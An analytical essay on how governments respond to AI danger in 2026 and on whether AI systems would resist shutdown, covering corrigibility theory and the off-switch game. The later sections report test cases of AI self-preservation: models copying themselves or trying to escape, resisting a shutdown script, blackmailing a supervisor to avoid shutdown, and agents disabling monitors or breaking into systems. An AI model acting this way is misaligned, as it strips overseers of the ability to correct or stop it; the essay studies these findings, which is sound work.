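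A better explanation is that people acted when they themselves would benefit. A bank that repaired its software protected its own accounts, whatever other banks did. The American government expected preventing skin cancers at home to be worth far more than the cost of replacing CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. But preparing for a pandemic costs money now and helps people years later, many of whom will never know that they would have fallen ill. Each country can also hope that others will do the work.

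A country that gave up nuclear weapons on its own would be at its rival's mercy, so each side needed to know that the other was keeping its promises. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited tests in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from far away. It allowed underground tests because the superpowers could not agree on inspections.

Avoiding nuclear war also depended partly on luck. *People will try to make ASI*, an essay written as a dialogue about artificial superintelligence, describes how in 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm before he knew it was one. The essay cites about 20 other close calls and concludes that humanity handled the danger less well than its survival suggests.

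Only a few companies build frontier AI models, most of them in the United States or China, and this concentration makes the danger easier to act on, as it did with ozone depletion. In other ways AI is closer to the harder cases, because a takeover would do no visible harm until it began, stopping development would be expensive, and nobody knows how much time governments have. Four famous examples are too few to show which of these differences matters most.

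### Valuable technologies that people held back

AI could be worth trillions of dollars, but people have held back very valuable technologies before. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes three cases, based on research by Jeffrey Heninger. One is geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, but climate scientists and campaigners have largely prevented even small experiments. Another is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner, but ethical objections hindered them.

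Social norms were powerful in all three cases, especially where regulators could enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules might not have survived the scandal. Regulators also had a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Warning shots can influence policy for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated.

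These cases are good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but they are weaker evidence about AI. According to AI Impacts, the biggest doubt is who would have collected most of the money. A cooler planet benefits everyone, and no company can charge for it, whereas AI companies can charge their customers. Construction of a nuclear power station is also obvious, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

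If a single AI system could take control, a rule that stopped nine out of ten developers from building one might not prevent a takeover. Partial limits work better on nuclear waste, because halving the number of power stations roughly halves the waste.

### When disasters lead to laws

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters affect legislation. He used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, to a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, so officials cannot decide how to present it before the public knows about it.

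Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that such events reliably attract attention but lead to new laws only under some conditions. It helps if an organised group already has proposals and can use the event to promote them. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation for earthquakes, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for hurricane victims. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress had been arguing about oil-spill law for well over a decade. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, supporters and opponents of nuclear power each used the event to argue for what they already believed.

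*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes a similar point from personal experience. Its author found the release of ChatGPT alarming because they had already spent years working out what such an advance would imply. People who had not done so saw only an impressive chatbot.

The attack on Hugging Face was a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because it showed that greater harm was possible and most officials learned of it when the public did. But it was a weak one, since the victim was one technology company, nobody died, and few voters noticed any difference in their lives.

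A stronger event might not lead to a better response. AI Impacts notes that after the Chernobyl disaster, much of the public concluded that nuclear power should be abandoned rather than made safer. People might also respond to a dangerous AI system by trying to build a more powerful one before their rivals do.

### Soares's argument from COVID-19

Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that people should not rely on governments to respond well to an AI disaster. He used the COVID-19 pandemic as a test case. Some scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, which is one kind of "gain-of-function" research. Soares thought that banning the riskiest work should have been easy after COVID-19 had killed millions of people, because governments paid for much of it and no large industry depended on it. Yet by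 his account campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He reasoned that if governments could not deal with the easier problem, they would probably fail at the harder one.

He considered two replies. The first was that AI may need only modest help from governments, so their failures would matter less. The second was that the people giving good advice about pandemics may have been too junior to have much influence, and might do better in twenty years. He had some sympathy for the second but doubted that senior advisers would make a large difference.

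His readers also objected that the pandemic was only one case, and that a government can fail at an easy task but succeed at a harder one. The United States responded strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and from 1991 it paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme. Readers also questioned whether campaigners had tried everything. One who knew about the lost $30 billion said it had too little support from voters, and that its supporters inside the administration could not protect it from competing interests. Another had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and found it surprisingly easy to influence.

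Later events also show that "approximately nothing" is too strong. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. That month, the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, though the United States did not take part. But both actions came five years after the pandemic began, and another president could reverse Trump's order.

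A more fundamental reply to Soares is that an AI takeover would threaten the people who make decisions. Politicians can neglect a danger that mostly affects the poor, foreigners or future generations, but they would lose power in a takeover and might lose their lives. One reader listed personal danger to decision-makers among the things that make a strong response more likely. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports this. The leaders of both superpowers had good reason to fear for their lives, and within ten months they had agreed to a direct communications link and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

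COVID-19 is a difficult case for this reply. It put the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, in intensive care in April 2020 and Trump in hospital that October, but neither Britain nor the United States then prepared for the next pandemic as thoroughly as Soares hoped. Personal danger seems to matter most when a leader believes in it and thinks a particular action would reduce it. Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, so the reply does not currently apply to him.

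*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* also includes Yudkowsky's comparison of why fear might restrain governments less with AI than with nuclear weapons. Nuclear bombs do not make money for their owners, and everyone knows which action would cause the catastrophe. Each step towards more powerful AI may produce more wealth until AI reaches a dangerous level that nobody can identify in advance, so a leader who fears death could still approve the next step.

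Soares was probably too pessimistic about whether warnings would have any effect. In 2022 a reader's prediction market gave a 7 per cent chance that a prominent event would lead mainstream AI researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028. After the Hugging Face attack, the heads of several AI companies publicly called for slower development. It remained uncertain whether governments would require a slowdown.

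### A stalled Congress

Some proposals predated the attack. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June. The bill would require developers of frontier models to report incidents, assess safety continuously and accept independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". In July the Democratic senator Mark Warner proposed a testing system led by the government's standards institute.

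The FRONTIER Act had supporters in both parties, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, who worked on it with Obernolte. But it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), this made it unpopular with some safety campaigners and Democrats.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to enter secured systems without permission, which the agents at Hugging Face had already shown, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

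By mid-September, warnings from the industry had made AI safety national news, but Congress was not close to passing a law. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Trump said the country already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, told Roll Call that he did not see a solution that would get a vote. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

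John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, told Semafor that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He still asked the Senate on 16 September to advance, by unanimous consent, a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. A single senator can block a bill under that procedure, and Rand Paul did. Paul asked whether doctors would need kill switches in software that analyses prescriptions (News, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). He proposed a committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

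Paul's objection was reasonable, since a badly written law could cover thousands of harmless programs. But the episode shows that a little resistance can stop a bill. Both senators accepted that superintelligence might be dangerous enough to deserve attention, yet no law or study resulted.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this one-page agreement, each company promises four layers of oversight:

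- controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Courts cannot enforce the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon came to the White House but did not sign.

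Supporters of the awareness argument see the accord as evidence of a quick response. It came ten weeks after the public learned who had attacked Hugging Face, and it directly addresses that kind of behaviour. Outside auditors might also catch problems that a company's own staff dismiss. The accord's signatories agreed to develop common standards that could later become law.

The accord is much weaker as a safeguard against a takeover. A company could sign it, receive an alarming report from its auditor and release the model anyway without breaking any law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An executive order the same day told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, but the new name did not affect what companies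 could do with the technology.

### What voters were rejecting

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor.

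Much of this vote was against data centres rather than dangerous AI. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Voters sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which people explained in their own words why they opposed data centres. Environmental damage came up in 28 per cent of answers, harm to quality of life in 15 per cent and higher utility bills in 10 per cent. A general distrust of AI and its makers came up in 13 per cent.

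AI was not the main issue either. Nazzaro and Frazin found in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centres mattered to over half of voters but were not their most important issue.

Opposition to data centres could still slow AI development, whatever the opponents' motives. Data centres give voters something local to object to, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* describes how resistance to nuclear power began as local opposition and grew into a national movement, with warning shots along the way. But a developer that cannot build in one state may build in another or abroad, and a politician can satisfy an angry town by lowering its electricity bills.

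Congress has so far moved fastest on household energy costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, named those costs among his priorities for 2027. Other Democrats plan bills on independent testing and companies' liability for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

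### What the new Congress could pass

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because with fewer, a minority can use a filibuster to prevent a final vote. A bill that Trump vetoes becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him. The table is based on every member voting and all Democrats voting in favour.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
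|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Finding four Republican senators looks possible, since Kennedy and Josh Hawley have already proposed AI safety bills, but it would be much harder to find eleven, along with 31 Republican representatives willing to defy their own president. Democrats also disagree among themselves. The National Law Review describes proposals that range from technical standards to a federal charter for AI companies like the one banks need. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version might please more Democrats but lose Republican votes.

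Congress can work around a veto by attaching AI rules to the annual defence bill or to spending bills, which a president is reluctant to reject. After a scandal over Nvidia's dealings in China, leaders of both parties in the House want this year's defence bill to limit sales of advanced chips to the country. Such limits could slow a rival but would not restrain an American company with a dangerous model.

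Committees can also summon executives to testify under oath without needing the president's signature. In October leading House Democrats asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Such reports would be useful, given how long OpenAI took to understand what its agents were doing. Once Democrats control the committees, they can back such requests with subpoenas.

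Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk. He thinks these workarounds could achieve a lot but not enough. He wants a law that slows the race while AI is near human level, but doubts that one strong enough could win a veto-proof majority. Supporters might have to weaken it until it was of little use. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, takes a more favourable view of a possible veto because it favours light rules that address core concerns without holding back innovation. Wiblin and Londono disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both expect the veto to favour milder laws.

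Another incident could increase support in Congress. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did more than anything else to build that support. He guesses that winning over Trump, or two-thirds of Congress, would take something at least as shocking. Like Birkland, he concludes that people should draft good laws before such an event. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

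Even a strong law might depend on the president, because Congress cannot make a reluctant administration use its legal powers in time. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in June would give the power to suspend a dangerous model to the commerce secretary. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order shutdowns. The president appoints both officials and can dismiss them.

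As of 4 December 2026, there was still no clear agreement on which ideas a final bill should contain, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and several states had begun passing their own laws.

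### Europe's powers and the talks with China

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess.

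So a large democratic government can pass a law like this without first suffering a disaster. But the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce these rules. The most capable models also come mainly from the United States, and an order to withdraw one from Europe would not stop its developer from running it in California.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a new dialogue with China. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. These arrangements could help each side recognise when an incident is an accident, but they do not limit either side's models. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and signed a nuclear test ban that August, so a communication channel can come shortly before a real restriction,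 though it can also exist for years without one.

### How fast governments need to be

More than four months after the public learned what OpenAI's agents had done, Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI safety. This is not slow compared with earlier cases:

| Event | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Partial ban on nuclear tests | Under 10 months |
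| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Publication of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 months |

AI is changing faster than the ozone layer did. If the length of task that agents can manage keeps doubling every seven months, as it has since 2019, it will grow sixteenfold in 28 months. A law adequate for the agents of July 2026 might come into force when much more capable ones are in use. Acting quickly is not enough either. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and Americans have argued ever since about whether its surveillance powers went too far.

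In 2026 the American government responded quickly where action was voluntary, and Congress made more progress on household bills and competition with China than on the danger of a takeover. This fits the earlier cases, in which people acted most readily when they stood to benefit. It also counts against the simplest form of the awareness argument, because most voters wanted the government to keep AI under human control and the government did not require companies to do so.

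But the missing law is weak evidence about what Congress will eventually do. Suppose someone thought in July that there was an even chance of a strict federal law by the end of 2028. Even if such a law was on its way, there might be a 90 per cent chance that Congress would not have passed it by early December. Seeing no law by then should lower the estimate only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47.

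The fate of a strict bill in 2027 would be more informative, particularly if another serious incident happened while Congress was considering it. Even then, the outcome would depend largely on one president's views and on an election in which AI was not the main issue. Another country, or the United States under another president, might respond differently to the same warning.

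## Whether an AI system would resist being switched off

The last premise of the awareness argument is that if a government or company decides to switch off a dangerous AI system, it will succeed. But the system might resist. Many people find this hard to believe, because animals avoid death through evolved instincts, and nobody has to build such an instinct into a machine.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines a machine with the objective of fetching coffee. A sufficiently intelligent machine can work out that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch becomes a step towards fetching the coffee. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine need not value its own existence. This is the argument for instrumental convergence applied to survival.

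The question applies only to a system that can take the possibility of shutdown into account and act on it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, as an example of one that cannot. MuZero's goals make no difference to whether people can turn it off. But an agent with a command line and internet access might copy itself to another server, block access to its power supply, or make promises or threats to the person who can switch it off.

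### What accepting correction would involve

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even if it has an incentive to resist. They wanted such a system to tolerate or help attempts to change it or turn it off, and not to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

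An agent that always shuts down when someone presses its button could still avoid being switched off by persuading its operator never to press it. It could also start a second agent that has no button, so *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only if any agents it has created have shut down too.

One approach is to make a system indifferent to shutdown. Suppose a robot expects to score 10 points by finishing its job. Its designers could also award it 10 points for shutting down when someone presses the button, so it would have no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains why this balance is fragile. The robot will leave the button alone if getting round it would lose it points, but will take the button apart if reusing the parts for its job would gain it even a tenth of a point. An indifferent robot also has no reason to repair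 a button that breaks by accident. Soares and his co-authors examined several designs and found that nobody had yet shown that any of them met all the requirements, which left the problem "wide-open".

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) describes a model meant to give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action and can take it immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

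Suppose the action would be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot's best option is to defer to the human, because her decision gives it information it lacks. If she switches it off, the action must have been harmful. The robot's goal is to benefit her, so letting her stop it serves that goal.

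Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human always judges correctly, deferring to the human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out good or bad, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. The result depends on the human having a reason for her choice. If shutdowns were random, the robot would learn nothing from them and gain nothing by waiting.

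Human error can reverse the result. Suppose now that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, and that the human makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time. Acting at once is worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1) = 9.89,

while deferring is worth

0.99 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × 0.05 × (−1) ≈ 9.40.

The robot now does better by bypassing the human. By its own reckoning, 84 per cent of her refusals would be mistakes.

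A general rule covers both examples. Let G be the expected benefit from the cases in which the action is good (its probability multiplied by its value), and L the expected harm from the cases in which it is bad. If the human errs with probability e, deferring is the best option when

e < min(G, L) / (G + L).

In the first example, G is 6 and L is 8, so the robot would defer even to a human who was wrong 40 per cent of the time. In the second, G is 9.9 and L is 0.01, so the robot would defer only if she was wrong less than about once in a thousand decisions. A system that is confident in its plans therefore has little reason to defer to a human who sometimes makes mistakes.

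An AI system would sometimes be right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child turn it off. But a system with badly mistaken beliefs would use the same reasoning to overrule a competent adult.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) develops this objection with the example of an AI assistant that is 90 per cent sure its user would like an expensive hotel. If the assistant asks, it might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers would mislead it, the assistant does best to book without asking. A wrong booking does little damage, but the same reasoning could apply to a system confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange.

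When human signals can mislead, whether a system in the off-switch game defers to people depends on what it believed about human values before it asked them. Neth points out that designers may find these starting beliefs as hard to get right as an exact specification of human values. The game was supposed to make such a specification unnecessary, because a system with the wrong idea of human values would still let people stop it.

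Making the system extremely uncertain is not a good solution either, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their model the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

The game's most demanding assumption is that the robot's goal is to benefit the human. A misaligned system might learn from a shutdown order exactly what people wanted and still have no reason to comply. The game therefore helps most with systems that are already largely aligned but may be wrong about details. How well it describes current AI systems is also uncertain, since nothing in their design obviously corresponds to a calculation of expected value.

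### Three theorems about a button

Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues had shown that agents that maximise expected utility often fail to meet these requirements. Thornley proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get someone to press it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no aversion to tampering with the button in itself. Designers might try to train such an aversion into the agent, but Thornley doubts they could be confident of success, because tampering can take many forms and they cannot reliably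 tell what a system has learned.

An agent with no preference about the button would avoid the problem, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might have a short run or a long one, and discover between zero and five facts in either. It always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair of outcomes and its preferences are consistent, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence how long it runs.

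One might hope that tampering would be too much trouble. The third theorem says that an agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also pay to control the button, and that more patient agents will pay more. For example, suppose an agent discovers ten facts a day and could run for 30 days, but there is a 10 per cent chance that people will switch it off after the first. If it ignores the button, it can expect to discover

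10 + 0.9 × 290 = 271 facts.

If the system instead spends the first day disabling its off button, it discovers no facts that day but 290 afterwards. An agent that cared only about the current day would have no reason to disable the button, but it would also be useless for any project that takes a month.

The theorems show that a safe agent must violate at least one of their assumptions. This does not prove that the problem is unsolvable, and Thornley treats it as a guide to where a solution might lie. He favours agents that cannot rank some pairs of outcomes and, in particular, have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would still try to do well in whatever time it had.

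The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a way this might fail. An agent could cause shutdown when its work was going badly and prevent it when its work was going well, while keeping the overall chance of shutdown the same. The agent would show no overall preference for staying on, but people would no longer control the button. Thornley replied in the comments that his proposal avoids this because interfering with the button uses up resources the agent could have spent on its work. His reply assumes that interference always leaves the agent with fewer resources for its work, which was not true of the robot that gained a tenth of a point from its button's parts.

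A reader of *The Shutdown Problem*, an online post about the theorems, suggested making obedience the main goal. If an agent aimed to follow instructions, an instruction to stop would not conflict with its goal. This is simpler than teaching a system everything people value, and it resembles how people already use AI models. The approach would still have to handle cases where instructions conflict, or where the agent could influence what people told it to do.

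Conitzer considers an even stranger solution, making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its second. Developers would put the system inside a weak barrier with an off switch just beyond it, and surround both with a much stronger barrier. A system that became capable enough to break through the weak barrier would switch itself off. For instance, the switch could be a website that shuts the system down when it visits, so the system would turn itself off as soon as it gained free access to the internet.

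Conitzer does not claim that this would certainly work. The system might choose a destructive way to shut itself down, or first create other systems to make sure the shutdown succeeded. Its developers might also restart it behind a harder barrier because they wanted the work done. The advantage over the awareness argument is that nobody would have to notice the danger and choose to stop the system, though people would still have to respect the warning.

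### A challenge to the theory

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future systems probably will too unless developers do a good deal to prevent it. But he denies it follows that systems would probably resist when people had asked them to stop and continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe.

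Russell's machine has only one goal, but Thorstad argues that a real system may have many. It might give weight to human welfare or to what people ask of it, and survival could serve one of its goals while damaging the others. Many goals would also be harder to achieve if humanity suffered a catastrophe. This is a stronger reason to doubt that a system would cause extinction than to doubt that it would take control. A system running a chain of shops would have no customers if everyone died, but it might do very well if people survived under its control.

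Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's first theorem is that a request to stop changes the situation. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, a system might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once people ask. An urgent request is also evidence that continuing may be dangerous, so a system that cared about the consequences would take it seriously. This second point comes from the off-switch game and has the same limits, since it applies only to a system that gives enough weight to people's wishes and trusts their judgement.

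Thorstad also criticises a result by the DeepMind researchers Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assumed that a system is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fit its behaviour in training. In a new situation, for every such goal that favours shutting down, there can be many that favour continuing, since a system that stays on has more options. Under this assumption, shutdown is unlikely. Thorstad replies that training also shapes how a model behaves in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour some requests to stop will probably honour others.

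This seems right for ordinary situations, where current models generalise well. It is less reassuring about situations in which a system really could take control. Developers cannot train a system on such cases, so good behaviour in training cannot rule out a treacherous turn.

Thorstad also warns that solving the problem could make systems worse at their jobs. Thornley and several co-authors have trained small agents to collect coins in simple grid-based games while choosing at random between longer and shorter games. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers a hundred, such an agent would still choose the short game about half the time. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax" and asks whether the danger is real enough to justify it. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the training is meant to let people decide how long an agent runs, and a company that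 wants a longer run can extend it itself.

Thorstad shows that the existing arguments do not establish that catastrophic resistance is likely, but he does not show that it is unlikely. Anyone who cites the off switch as a reason not to worry also needs evidence that systems would comply, so the gaps he identifies weaken confidence on both sides.

### What models did in tests

In 2024, experiments began to provide evidence on whether language models would resist being switched off. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, describes tests by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to escape when it had information that it faced shutdown. This happened in a small percentage of the cases in which the testers had strongly told it to achieve its goal at all costs. Apollo added that the model was not capable enough to succeed. In the same tests, a version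 of Claude that learned a new model would replace it reasoned that it should copy itself to another server.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, carried out a more systematic test. As Thorstad reports, they gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems, and a model had to run a command to receive each new one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

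Explicit instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when they made clear that it should allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. It fell to 2 per cent when they added that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

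In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It put pressure on the fictional person responsible for the decision, which goes further than getting round a technical obstacle.

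### Survival, persistence or confusion

The models in these tests might have been protecting themselves, trying to finish their work, misunderstanding their instructions, or playing a part in a story. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by changing the setup, because each predicts a different response to the change.

Persistence with the task explains the mathematics test better than a general drive to survive does. The models had a list of problems to solve, and nothing suggested that shutdown would do more than interrupt that work. The result is close to what Russell's example predicts, although some people dismiss it because it doesn't point to a survival drive. Russell's machine has no separate wish to live and disables its switch so that it can get the coffee.

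A more damaging explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. The models were told to solve the problems and warned that they would soon shut down, and they may have treated the warning as an obstacle to the job. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in 2025. Thorstad reports that they gave three leading models Palisade's strengthened instructions and also told them how to comply, which was to keep requesting the next problem. The models stopped resisting altogether.

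The researchers also tried telling the models that they were to shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. A model that resisted in order to survive should have resisted more after hearing this, but the resistance again disappeared. The result also counts against role-play as an explanation in this test, because stories about machines that fight back often start with a machine learning that it will be replaced.

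Role-play is a more plausible explanation of the blackmail. An affair, a deadline and a supervisor with a secret resemble a fictional plot, and language models learn from a great deal of fiction. Researchers could test this explanation by hiding the same choice among hundreds of dull emails and seeing whether the model still made the threat. Even if role-play fully explained the behaviour, it could still cause harm, because an agent with access to a real email account would send a real threat while playing a blackmailer.

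Given the follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, confusion is the best explanation for much of the resistance in the mathematics test. Confusion does not fully explain the behaviour of Grok 4, which resisted in about two-thirds of cases after the researchers told it to allow shutdown even at the expense of its task. That instruction may still have left it unclear what allowing shutdown required. OpenAI faces a similar question about the agents that disabled their monitors in October 2026.

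### From staged tests to real use

The tests refute the claim that an AI system would resist shutdown only if somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. They do not show how often deployed systems would resist. One extra sentence changed Grok 4's rate from 67 to 2 per cent, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. The researchers also used a shutdown script that the model could get round, whereas an operator can often stop a program from outside without warning.

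Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. The Palisade study used one kind of task, and no one would have been harmed if the models had kept working. Most of the thirteen models showed little sign of resistance, and after the first instruction to allow shutdown, it was mainly Grok 4 that resisted. However, before that instruction, the three most capable models resisted most. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is a reason to repeat the test on newer models.

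Staged tests can also underestimate the danger, because models may recognise that they are being tested. Agents in real use may also have longer tasks, wider permissions and less careful instructions than those in tests. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that some users will tell their agents to succeed at all costs, as Apollo's testers did.

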